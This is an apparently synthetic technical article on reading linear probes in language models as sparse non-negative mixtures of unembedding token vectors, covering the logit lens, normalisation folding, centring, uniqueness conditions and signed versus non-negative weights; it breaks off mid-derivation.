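# Reading linear probes in language models as non-negative mixtures of output token vectors

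## Probes, token vectors and the problem of reading a direction

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the internal vectors of a language model, usually to detect a property of the text the model is processing, such as positive sentiment or falsehood. Training yields one number for each dimension of those vectors, which means several thousand numbers for a large model. Together these numbers define a direction, and the further a vector lies along it, the more confidently the probe assigns the text to one class. A researcher can measure how often the probe is right but can't tell from the numbers alone what it is detecting.

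One way to read the probe's direction is to express it as a short weighted list of words from the model's vocabulary. This may work because the model already has a vector for each vocabulary item, which it uses to choose the next word, and these vectors have the same number of dimensions as the probe.

Even an accurate probe can mislead a researcher who cannot read its direction. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a model that represents "red" as one direction and "triangle" as another. A probe that points along the sum of the two may seem to reveal a separate "red triangle" feature, though the model has none. A researcher who could read the probe as "red" plus "triangle" would easily catch the mistake.

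### Hidden states and token scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update as follows, omitting normalisation:

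$$h^{l+1} = h^{l} + \text{attention}(h^{l}) + \text{feedforward}\big(h^{l} + \text{attention}(h^{l})\big)$$

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. The running vector $h$ at one layer and one token position is the *hidden state*, which many papers call the residual-stream activation. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Later layers add information to it until the model can predict the next token from it.

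The model makes that prediction using its *unembedding matrix*, which has one row per vocabulary token. The row for token $t$ is the *token vector* $u_t$. Its dot product with the final hidden state is the token's *logit*, a score that can be positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The largest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, according to nostalgebraist's 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The Gemma-2 model in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) has 256,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,608 numbers.

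Between the last layer and the unembedding matrix sits one more step, the final normalisation, which is easy to forget. In the variant that Gemma-2 uses, the model divides the hidden state by the root-mean-square size of its entries, $\text{rms}(h)$, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Writing $g$ for the list of gains and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot \left( g \odot \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)} \right)$$

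The Gemma-2 replication reports stored gain weights from roughly −1.10 to 81.50. The model adds one to each, so the normalisation magnifies some dimensions about eightyfold and nearly erases others. Multiplying a Gemma-2 vector by the unembedding matrix alone, which the replication calls the incorrect lens, therefore gives token scores that the model would never compute.

The word "lens" comes from nostalgebraist's post on the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. On GPT-2, the top tokens were typically nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of the right part of speech, then good guesses at the next word. The lens could fail on another model, because a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and make the lens useless without losing any information. Nostalgebraist's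 explanation is that each layer of GPT-2 only adds to what it receives, which tends to keep the coordinates stable.

The stability has limits. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the logit lens "often brittle" and train a separate correction for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that intermediate features may occupy different subspaces from the final output. A probe at a middle layer has the same problem. Some methods address it by mapping the token vectors back to the probe's layer, as the July 2026 paper does with its J-lens vectors.

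### How a probe gets its direction

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs them all through the model without changing the model, and records the hidden state at one layer. The state may come from a single position, often the last token, or from an average over positions. In the version that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes, the positive states carry the label 1 and the negative states the label 0, and logistic regression fits a weight vector to them. In full, logistic regression chooses a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

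$$p(\text{positive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the labels. The vector $w$ is the *probe direction* and $b$ is the *bias*. The bias sets the threshold: the probe answers "positive" when $w \cdot h$ exceeds $-b$. It has no effect on which of two hidden states scores higher, so the whole problem of interpretation lies in $w$.

Subtracting the average negative state from the average positive state also gives a direction, and it takes less computation than training a probe. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats trained probe directions as approximations of this difference, whereas the steering-vector paper stresses that logistic regression can find a direction that separates the classes better. Both can be right, depending on how the states in each class scatter. If they scatter equally in every dimension,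 the two directions coincide (under the usual textbook assumptions). If the scatter is uneven, the classifier tilts $w$ away from noisy dimensions. That tilt may improve accuracy, but it corrects for noise, so there is no particular reason to expect a word to describe it.

*AdaptiveK* (2025) lists earlier work that found linear directions for space and time, political ideology, game states, truthfulness and sentiment. For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues also changed the polarity of a model's output by intervening on a single dimension. Most probe results do not include such an intervention. A probe's accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the hidden state, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may hold decodable information that it never uses.

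### Ranking every token against the direction

The simplest way to read a probe is to treat $w$ as if it were a hidden state. One computes $u_t \cdot w$ for every token in the vocabulary, including the gains of the final normalisation, and sorts the tokens by score. The division by root-mean-square size does not affect the order, because it rescales every score by the same factor. This *token ranking* requires one matrix multiplication and no data.

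Ranking tokens this way sometimes works well on other kinds of vector. Zhang and colleagues describe single neurons whose output weights favour "press", "news" and "media", and a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks hidden states into many rarely active parts) whose top tokens include "Food" and "food". It can work less well on trained probes. The rankings in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) were not semantically meaningful at any layer.

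Even a ranking full of sensible words can be repetitive, as the pair "Food" and "food" suggests. Vocabularies contain many near-copies of the same word, with and without a capital or a leading space, and these have similar vectors and so similar scores. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) prints top-six lists for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole passage, so its evidence concerns rankings in general, not probes. For an embedding model built on Mistral, the raw list held a comma, an opening bracket and the words "the", "in", "a" and "and". After the paper's filter removed the influence of frequent words, the list read "hidden", "activation", "hidden", "Hidden", "lens", "activ". The filtered list is much better, but its six entries cover only about three ideas.

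A toy case with invented numbers shows what goes missing. Suppose hidden states have three dimensions and four tokens have these vectors:

- "red": (1, 0, 0)
- "Red": (0.98, 0, 0.2)
- "RED": (0.98, 0, −0.2)
- "triangle": (0, 1, 0)

Suppose the probe direction is twice "red" plus once "triangle", which is (2, 1, 0). The ranking gives "red" a score of 2, "Red" and "RED" 1.96 each, and "triangle" 1. No combination of the top three tokens can rebuild the direction, because all three have a zero in the second dimension, which holds a fifth of the direction's squared length. A reader who looked only at those three would therefore see a probe for redness and miss the "triangle" part. If the vocabulary had thirty spellings of "red", "triangle" would not appear in any list of ordinary length.

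The algebra behind this is short. If $w$ is a sum of token vectors with weights $a_s$, then the ranking score of token $t$ is

$$u_t \cdot w = \sum_s a_s \, (u_t \cdot u_s)$$

so each token collects credit for its overlap with every token in the sum. "Red" has a weight of zero in the toy probe and still scores nearly as high as "red". The scores would be proportional to the weights only if all token vectors were perpendicular to one another and equally long, which is impossible here: a space of 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 perpendicular vectors, and GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens.

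*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) illustrates the difference between listing a vector's neighbours and breaking the vector into parts, though again not with a probe. The paper lists the 30 words nearest to GPT-2's input vector for "season", which mix several meanings. It then breaks the same vector into a few directions that an algorithm had learned from the embeddings, and the words associated with each direction suggest one natural interpretation. The evidence is preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, and covers only two words, "season" and "physics". The parts are also learned directions rather than tokens.

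### The identity behind a token mixture

Taking a probe apart means finding a *token mixture*, a weighted sum of token vectors with weights of zero or more, that equals the probe direction or comes close to it. Suppose for the moment that the match is exact:

$$w = \sum_t a_t u_t, \qquad a_t \ge 0$$

Take the dot product of both sides with any hidden state $h$, and

$$w \cdot h = \sum_t a_t \, (u_t \cdot h)$$

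The right-hand side is a weighted sum of token scores, so the probe's output on any text, including unseen text, is the bias plus this sum. If $h$ is the final hidden state after normalisation, the token scores are the model's logits. If the probe works on final states before normalisation, the researcher first multiplies each token vector by the gains, and each score then equals the logit times $\text{rms}(h)$, a positive factor common to all tokens at that position. At earlier layers, the scores are only as meaningful as the lens that supplies the token vectors.

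Here is a sentiment probe with three tokens and invented numbers. The weights are 0.5 for "great", 0.3 for "lovely" and 0.2 for "recommend", and the bias is −2.

| Invented review | Score of "great" | Score of "lovely" | Score of "recommend" | Weighted sum | After bias | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Flat | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 13% |
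| Sarcastic | 5.5 | −1 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 61% |

The sarcastic review is wrongly classified as positive. The table shows that the error comes from "great", which contributes 2.75 to a sum of 2.45, while the other two tokens contribute nothing or slightly lower the sum. The thousands of numbers in the original probe would give the same 61%, but without showing how much each token contributes.

Real probes will not be this tidy. Three token vectors cover three dimensions out of, say, 4,608, and a trained direction will practically never lie exactly within them. Something remains, the *residual* $r$, and the honest form of the identity is

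$$w \cdot h = \sum_t a_t \, (u_t \cdot h) + r \cdot h$$

The effect of the residual $r$ depends on how much hidden states vary along it as well as on its length, so a small $r$ can matter more than a large one. Allowing more tokens shrinks the residual, but a direction can then have many different decompositions into token vectors, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. The July 2026 paper makes this point about its J-lens vectors. The weights mean little until some further restriction selects among the decompositions.

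Whether token vectors can rebuild a probe is an empirical question, but there is one theoretical argument that they should. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that a classifier built on the direction of a token such as "France" should also recognise "the country of the Eiffel Tower", because the same feature lies along the same direction whatever the wording. The simplest version of its method uses the hidden states of the class names as class directions, with no training. Because these directions are hidden states rather than rows of the unembedding matrix, the argument supports token mixtures only indirectly.

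### Ancestors: verbalizers and AutoPrompt

The idea of scoring a class by the words a model would produce predates its use for reading probes. Around 2020, researchers began turning text classification into a fill-in-the-blank question so that they could classify text with few labelled examples. Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze, in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020), defined a *verbalizer* as a map from each label to one word of the vocabulary, such as "Yes" for one label and "No" for the other. The predicted label is the one whose word the model scores highest in the blank.

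Hu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning*, replaced the single word for each class with a large set, so that "physics" as well as "science" could count towards the class SCIENCE. When they had a few training examples, they also learned a positive weight for each word, with the weights in each class summing to one, and scored the class by the weighted sum of the words' log-probabilities. This is very nearly a token mixture. A log-probability is the logit minus a quantity shared by every word in the vocabulary, and because the weights sum to one, that quantity cancels when two classes are compared. The boundary between two classes therefore depends only on the difference between two non-negative mixtures of logits. However, Hu and colleagues were building a classifier out of words rather than explaining an existing direction.

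*AutoPrompt* (2020) came closer to that. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues needed label words for BERT and RoBERTa, two models of that period that fill in blanks. They trained a logistic classifier (a probe) on the hidden state at the blank, then applied it to every word's output vector and kept the highest-scoring words for each label. They used the classifier only to choose the words. To make predictions, they added up the chosen words' probabilities with equal weight, under a separately optimised prompt, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well a few tokens can replace a probe.

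Shin and colleagues' example words for contradiction between two sentences are "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor", which fit the concept, although the first two differ only in capitalisation. Their examples for positive sentiment are "partnership", "extraordinary" and the fragment "bla", and those for the neutral relation between sentences are the fragments "ponents", "lary" and "uated". On a balanced test, BERT's precision was 74.9% for contradiction and 36.8% for neutral. Shin and colleagues suggest that the method works better for concepts with natural label words, which is plausible, but neutral pairs may simply be harder to recognise.

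Someone who wants to read an existing probe as a token mixture therefore has three questions to answer. What property, if any, do the chosen tokens and their weights describe? How much accuracy does the classifier lose when the mixture replaces the original direction? And does the probe's score rise and fall with the described property on texts that weren't used to fit the mixture?

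## What non-negative weights and sparsity each restrict

A token mixture obeys two constraints: no weight is negative, and only a small number of weights, $k$, are positive. After one routine adjustment to the token vectors, non-negative weights can reconstruct any probe direction exactly if $k$ is not limited, even though the sign constraint removes half of the possible values of every weight. The sign constraint mainly affects how a person can interpret the mixture, with both benefits and drawbacks.

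### The cone of a dictionary

The vectors that a mixture may use form its *dictionary*, here one vector per allowed token. The directions that non-negative weights can produce from a dictionary form its *cone*:

$$\text{cone} = \Big\{ \sum_t a_t u_t \;:\; a_t \ge 0 \Big\}$$

Non-negative mixtures of two token vectors form a flat wedge with its tip at the origin, and mixtures of three that don't share a plane form a solid, pyramid-like shape. Adding another vector enlarges the cone only if that vector points outside it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the reconstructions of sparse autoencoders whose features cannot go negative as lying in a sparse non-negative span, which is also a cone.

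Suppose a two-dimensional model has three tokens, A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (3, 3). Their cone is the narrow wedge between A and B, and C lies inside it. Now take the probe direction $w = (-1, 0)$. Its dot products with the three tokens are −2, −1 and −3. For a mixture $m = \sum_t a_t u_t$, the squared error is

$$\lVert w - m \rVert^2 = \lVert w \rVert^2 - 2\sum_t a_t \,(u_t \cdot w) + \lVert m \rVert^2$$

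Because every $u_t \cdot w$ is negative, any positive weight increases the error, so the best mixture contains no tokens. The direction (0, 1) also lies outside the wedge, but its closest mixture, 0.4 times B, captures 80% of the direction's squared length.

The token list is empty here only because the token vectors all lie on one side of the origin, so it is not evidence that the probe detects something no word describes. If the token vectors surrounded the origin, the cone of their non-negative mixtures would be the whole space. They surround it exactly when every nonzero hidden state gives at least one token a positive score. A single forward pass can rule this out if the logits at some position are all negative or all positive.

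If a direction is exactly a non-negative mixture of token vectors, it needs at most $d$ tokens, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, by Carathéodory's theorem. If a mixture uses more than $d$ tokens, their vectors $u_t$ are linearly dependent, so some numbers $c_t$, at least one of them positive, satisfy $\sum_t c_t u_t = 0$. Subtracting the same multiple of $c_t$ from each token's weight therefore leaves the mixture unchanged. As the multiple increases from zero, at least one weight eventually reaches zero, and that token can be dropped while the other weights are still non-negative. Repeating this leaves at most $d$ tokens.

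### Centring the token vectors

The usual way to make token vectors surround the origin is to subtract their average, $\bar u$, from each. In the example, the average is (2, 2).

| Token | Vector | Dot product with (−1, 0) | Centred vector | Dot product with (−1, 0) after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | −2 | (0, −1) | 0 |
| B | (1, 2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (3, 3) | −3 | (1, 1) | −1 |

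Centred B is the probe direction, so centring gives a perfect token reading to a probe that had none. The three centred vectors divide the plane into three wedges, and every direction falls in one of them. For instance, (1, 0) is centred A plus centred C, and (0, 1) is centred B plus centred C. Centring does not change the order of the tokens, so B still comes first.

For any dictionary of centred vectors, non-negative weights reach every direction that signed weights reach. The vectors sum to zero, so the negative of one equals the sum of all the others. A negative weight on one token can therefore be replaced by adding an equal positive weight to each of the others. When the vocabulary is much larger than $d$, the reachable directions normally cover the whole space.

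Centring does not disturb the model's predictions. The softmax is unaffected when the same vector is added to every token vector, as Park, Choe and Veitch point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), because every logit shifts by the same amount. A probe's score, however, is not a softmax, and for a mixture the shift remains:

$$\sum_t a_t \,(u_t - \bar u)\cdot h \;=\; \sum_t a_t \,(u_t \cdot h) \;-\; \Big(\sum_t a_t\Big)\,(\bar u \cdot h)$$

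The average token score, $\bar u \cdot h$, varies between hidden states, so the probe's constant bias cannot absorb it. After centring, a weight on "great" means that the probe responds when "great" scores above the average token, which can happen even while its own score is falling. Each vocabulary entry counts once in the average, so an obscure fragment influences it as much as "the" does. In terms of the original vectors, centring also adds a small negative weight on every token in the dictionary, which lets the mixture represent directions that an uncentred one cannot.

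The guarantee requires subtracting the average of the dictionary in use. If a researcher keeps only 20,000 readable words but subtracts the average of the full vocabulary, the resulting vectors may not sum to zero and may still all lie on one side of the origin.

In earlier work on images, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, wrote the image vectors of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one space, as non-negative mixtures of word vectors. They found that images and texts occupied two separate cones, so they subtracted the average image vector from the images and the average word vector from a dictionary of 10,000 common caption words, then rescaled every vector to length one. Rescaling vectors by positive factors does not change their cone. A probe direction does not itself need centring, because it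 is a set of weights for scoring hidden states, not one of a group of vectors with an average to subtract.

### How much sparsity rules out

A guarantee that a mixture needs at most $d$ tokens doesn't help a reader when $d$ is 4,608, as in the Gemma-2 model discussed earlier. Bhalla and colleagues recommend about 10 to 30 words per image, and a readable description of a probe can hardly be longer. Most directions can't be written as a mixture of so few token vectors.

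A rough calculation shows how much each constraint limits the fit. Suppose Gemma-2's 256,000 token vectors and the probe all pointed in random directions. The closest token would then capture a little under 0.5% of the probe's squared length, and the ten closest together about 3.8%. Allowing negative weights would effectively double the dictionary, since each token would also supply its opposite, and would raise the ten-token figure to about 4.1%. Using 4,608 tokens instead of ten would raise it to 100%, with or without negative weights.

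Real token vectors are not random, and token mixtures should fit a probe for a property that words express far better than they fit a random direction. A later section covers measurements of how much better. The calculation still gives a useful baseline. A ten-token mixture that captures 5% of a probe's squared length does hardly better than chance. The calculation also shows why allowing negative weights is unlikely to fix a poor fit, unless the probe contrasts one set of words with another.

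### When only one mixture fits

There are many ways to build a direction from token vectors, but requiring non-negative weights sometimes leaves only one. *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, 2008) gives a condition for this. Applied to tokens, the condition is that some hidden state gives every token a positive score. If it holds and a sufficiently sparse exact mixture exists, no other non-negative mixture produces the same direction.

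How sparse a mixture must be to guarantee uniqueness depends on the dictionary's *coherence*, which in its simplest form is the largest cosine, $\mu$, between two of its vectors. A standard bound guarantees uniqueness when $k < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$. Vocabularies have high coherence because they contain near-copies. In the toy vocabulary of the previous section, "red" and "Red" have a cosine of 0.98, so the bound is 1.01 and covers only mixtures of a single token. Bruckstein and colleagues note that transforming the system beforehand can reduce its coherence. The bound is also a worst case, so a mixture of dissimilar words may well be unique even if it exceeds the bound.

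Centring creates a more basic difficulty. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, prove that the condition holds exactly when the origin lies outside the set of all weighted averages of the dictionary vectors. They also prove that when the condition fails, no non-negative solution is unique, however sparse. Centred vectors have an average of exactly zero, so they always fail. The reason is easy to see in the three-token example, where adding the same amount to all three weights changes nothing:

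$$(-1, 0) \;=\; B \;=\; A + 2B + C \;=\; 5A + 6B + 5C$$

A researcher has to choose between a dictionary that reaches every direction and one that gives a unique non-negative mixture. To reach every direction, the token vectors must surround the origin, and then no mixture is unique. Without centring, the probe will often lie outside the cone of non-negative mixtures. The closest mixture is then unique, barring coincidences among the token vectors, but it may match the probe poorly or even contain no tokens.

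*Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) shows that requiring non-negative weights can work about as well as an explicit penalty on the weights, provided that the dictionary has some additional properties. This leaves no penalty strength to tune. Non-negativity cannot replace the penalty for centred token vectors, because adding the same amount to every weight leaves the mixture unchanged, and non-negativity alone does not stop the weights from growing this way.

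Choosing among the mixtures therefore requires another rule. One option is to choose the mixture with the smallest total weight, which picks B (total 1) over A + 2B + C (total 4). *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) analyses when exactly one mixture has the smallest total. This is easier to satisfy than requiring that only one non-negative mixture exist, because it allows other mixtures with larger totals.

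Choosing the mixture with the smallest total weight can also fail when tokens have near-copies. Let "red" be (1, 0, 0), "Red" (1, 0, 0.2) and "RED" (1, 0, −0.2). Half of "Red" plus half of "RED" equals "red", so the pair has a total weight of 1, the same as "red" alone. If the two capitalised vectors were slightly longer, the rule would prefer the pair. Choosing the mixture with the fewest tokens gives the obvious answer, "red", in both cases. Sparsity therefore keeps the list short and also decides between mixtures that non-negativity allows.

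### What non-negative weights buy

Signed weights allow descriptions in which large positive and negative terms almost cancel. In the vocabulary of the previous section, "Red" is (0.98, 0, 0.2) and "RED" is (0.98, 0, −0.2). A signed mixture can produce the third dimension as 2.5 times "Red" minus 2.5 times "RED". If the two spellings differed by a tenth as much, the weights would be 25 and −25. A reader would take such a probe for a strong detector of something related to red, but it responds only to capitalisation.

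With non-negative weights this can't happen as long as the chosen tokens do not point away from one another. If all their pairwise dot products are zero or more, then

$$\lVert m \rVert^2 \;=\; \sum_t a_t^2 \lVert u_t \rVert^2 + \sum_{s \ne t} a_s a_t \,(u_s \cdot u_t) \;\ge\; a_t^2 \lVert u_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{for each token } t$$

and no weight can exceed $\lVert m \rVert / \lVert u_t \rVert$. A large weight then always indicates a large part of the direction. Centring weakens this protection, because centred vectors can have negative dot products: in the three-token example, a weight of 100 on each of A, B and C adds up to nothing. Cancellation on that scale is unlikely among ten tokens in thousands of dimensions, but it costs almost nothing to compute the pairwise dot products of the chosen tokens and check.

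Non-negative weights also ensure that raising one listed token's score while the others stay fixed cannot lower the probe's score. A reader can therefore treat the whole list as evidence for the positive class without tracking signs. A token's contribution can still be negative, as "lovely" was for the sarcastic review, because its score can be negative.

Classical sparse coding, from the 1990s, allowed signed weights. Lee and Seung's non-negative matrix factorisation (1999) required both the weights and the parts to be non-negative. Parts could therefore only add, which tends to make them recognisable pieces of the whole. A token mixture resembles both methods, but it combines non-negative weights with token vectors that contain many negative numbers.

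The usual argument for non-negative weights is that people find them easier to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues write that "negative semantics remain unintuitive and difficult to conceptualize", and cite research on interpretable word embeddings by Murphy and colleagues (2012) and Faruqui and colleagues (2015), among others. Their own theory assumes that each concept is present in an image to some degree, from zero upwards. That is reasonable for images, since a dog can be absent from a photograph but can't be present to a negative degree, but much less so for a probe. A probe direction comes from a contrast between two classes, and the researcher chooses which class to label 1. Swapping the labels turns $w$ into $-w$, so a constraint that treats the two differently needs some other justification.

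### Probe directions and activation directions

Much of the evidence on signs concerns *steering vectors*, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Steering vectors have the same number of entries as probe directions but play a different role. Taking the dot product of a hidden state with a probe direction or a token vector gives a score. A steering vector is a displacement from one hidden state to another, as is the difference between two class averages.

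Park and colleagues make the distinction precise for the final layer. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". The softmax gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid h)}{P(\text{king} \mid h)} = (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}) \cdot h$$

If the differences for all such pairs are positive multiples of one direction, that direction measures the concept, because its dot product with $h$ determines the odds of the female word over the male one, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues suggest treating it as an ideal probe. A trained probe may also pick up correlations in its data. If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could also detect maleness, whereas the direction built from word pairs would not.

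The experiments tested the idea on a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the word pairs lined up with a shared direction far better than random pairs did. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, with no training on those passages.

Intervention requires a different vector, one that raises the odds of "queen" over "king" when added to $h$ and leaves unrelated odds, such as those of "King" over "king", unchanged. This vector is in the space of hidden states, so it rescales differently from a probe direction. Dividing the second entry of every hidden state by ten and multiplying the second entry of every token vector by ten leaves all logits unchanged, so training could have produced either version of the model. A probe direction of (1, 1) must become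 (1, 10) to give the same scores, so if it matched the token vector (1, 1) before, it still matches that token's vector after the change. A steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1), and its cosine with the token vector drops from 1 to 0.2 even though the model behaves identically.

An exact token mixture for a probe therefore survives any such change of coordinates, and one for a steering vector generally doesn't. (An approximate mixture for a probe is less secure, because which mixture counts as closest depends on how one measures distance.) To move between the two spaces, Park and colleagues introduce the *causal inner product*, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. Their estimate of it uses the covariance of the token vectors across the vocabulary:

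$$\langle u, u' \rangle_C = u^\top \,\text{Cov}(u)^{-1}\, u', \qquad v_{\text{steer}} = \text{Cov}(u)^{-1}\, w_{\text{concept}}$$

Tests of the conversion used prompts such as "Long live the". Adding more of the male-to-female steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

By the same formula, a researcher who wants to read a steering vector in tokens should first multiply it by $\text{Cov}(u)$. Training a probe on the same two classes avoids the conversion. The formula is uncertain because it depends on an assumption about how concepts are distributed over the vocabulary, and because Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing it over a family of similar formulas. They also did not study intermediate layers, where most probes operate. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product captured much of the same structure, although it tied word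 frequency to many unrelated concepts. Skipping the conversion may therefore do only moderate harm at the final layer. Still, a result on activations, such as the J-space decompositions of the July 2026 paper, does not automatically carry over to probes.

### Two-sided concepts and absences

The ideal probe for "queen rather than king" subtracts the "king" vector from the "queen" vector, which a non-negative mixture cannot do directly. Suppose the first dimension stands for royalty and the second for femaleness, with "queen" at (1, 1) and "king" at (1, −1). The difference is (0, 2), which has only a femaleness component. If these are the only two tokens, the best non-negative mixture is "queen" with a weight of 1, which captures half of the squared length of the difference but also includes royalty. Adding words such as "waitress" or "schoolgirl", which share only their femaleness with "queen",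 would dilute the royalty, but each added word counts toward the limit of $k$ tokens, which is small.

The alternative is to fit one mixture to $w$ and another to $-w$, and present the two lists side by side. In the example, the first list is "queen" and the second is "king", and subtracting the second mixture from the first gives exactly (0, 2). Each list remains non-negative and easy to read. When their total weights are equal, the average token score cancels in the subtraction, so centring no longer affects the meaning of the combined score.

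Two lists do not help when one side of the probe is defined by the absence of something. Suppose a probe's positive class is "any language except French". The natural description is a negative weight on French words, but a non-negative fit can't use one, and the vocabulary has no token for "not French". The fit will instead choose tokens that point away from the French ones, perhaps a handful of English words. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the probe detects English, when it also responds to German.

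Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) documented this kind of error in real vectors in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They built a steering vector for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B by averaging the difference between hidden states on prompts ending with the corrigible answer and prompts ending with the other answer. They then decomposed it with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features, whose activations cannot be negative. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the non-corrigible prompts, so the steering vector should have negative weights on them, but the autoencoder assigned them zero.

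Some of the missing negative weights reappeared as positive weights on other features. Feature 14004 was active on the non-corrigible prompts, and the steering vector pointed away from it. Feature 3517 was hardly active on either kind of prompt, but it has a cosine of −0.82 with feature 14004, so the autoencoder gave it a positive weight. Negative differences were also common across behaviours. For each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, Mayne and colleagues found that 44 to 58 of the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of prompt had negative differences.

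Mayne and colleagues found a second fault, which does not affect token mixtures. The autoencoder's biases were so large compared with the steering vectors that a vector of all zeros produced nearly the same top features. A token mixture is fitted directly to the direction and has no such biases. The problem with signs does apply, in principle, to any direction that comes from a contrast, including a trained probe. But Mayne and colleagues studied mean differences and learned features, so their figure of about half is not an estimate for probes and tokens.

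Later researchers let autoencoder features go negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that non-negativity splits a contrast such as male and female into two redundant features. Their autoencoder keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values. On four language models it reconstructed hidden states more accurately than two non-negative designs at most levels of sparsity, and one of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The signed features had a smaller advantage in steering. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with them raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 and 79.1 for the non-negative designs.

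The "man" and "woman" feature is only one example, and a broader test gives less reason to expect neat opposites. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained signed autoencoders at three sites in each of two models. With half as many features, these reconstructed hidden states about as well as a non-negative autoencoder, and in some cases better. Between 4% and 77% of the signed features made substantial use of both signs, depending on the site and the size of the autoencoder. But in a blinded audit, a judge could seldom name an opposition between the two sides of a feature. The same was true of nearly opposite pairs of features in a non-negative autoencoder. Allowing both signs mostly reduced the number of features needed by letting one direction serve two uses.

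A token dictionary gains nothing from that saving, since its vectors are fixed and already outnumber the dimensions. Negative weights on tokens are therefore worth allowing only if a reader can interpret them. A reader can interpret a negative weight on "king" in a gender probe, but probably not one on most words, judging by learned features. For example, a weight of −0.4 on "Tuesday" doesn't suggest any particular kind of text. A sensible default is to fit separate non-negative lists for $w$ and $-w$, then use a signed fit as a check. If a few negative weights improve the fit far more than the same number of extra positive ones, the probe is probably responding to an absence or a contrast that the two lists don't capture.

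## Choosing the token vectors for a layer

A mixture can only contain words whose vectors are in its dictionary, and different versions of those vectors can give the same probe different word lists. Before fitting the mixture, a researcher has to combine each row of the unembedding matrix with the final normalisation, choose the centring and scaling, and decide which tokens to keep. If the probe sits at an earlier layer, the researcher must also decide whether to map the token vectors back to that layer, which is the largest of these decisions and the most studied.

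### Folding in the final normalisation

*Folding* moves the fixed parts of the final normalisation into the token vectors. For Gemma-2, this only means multiplying each row by the gains. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries and, at the end, adds a learned vector $\beta$. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fold in the mean subtraction too. Written out in full, the logit is

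$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot h}{s(h)} + u_t \cdot \beta, \qquad \tilde u_t = g \odot u_t - \text{mean}(g \odot u_t)\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $s(h)$ is the number by which the normalisation divides and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The folded vector $\tilde u_t$ goes into the dictionary. At the last layer, the formula should reproduce the model's logits up to rounding error, which makes a mistake in the folding easy to catch.

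The term $u_t \cdot \beta$ doesn't depend on the hidden state, so it cannot be part of a direction. But if a researcher passes $w$ through the full final normalisation as though it were a hidden state, tokens for which this term is large rank higher for every probe.

The divisor $s(h)$ changes with the input and cannot be folded in at all. If a mixture matches the probe exactly, the probe answers "positive" when

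$$\sum_t a_t\,(\text{logit}_t - u_t \cdot \beta) > -\frac{b}{s(h)}$$

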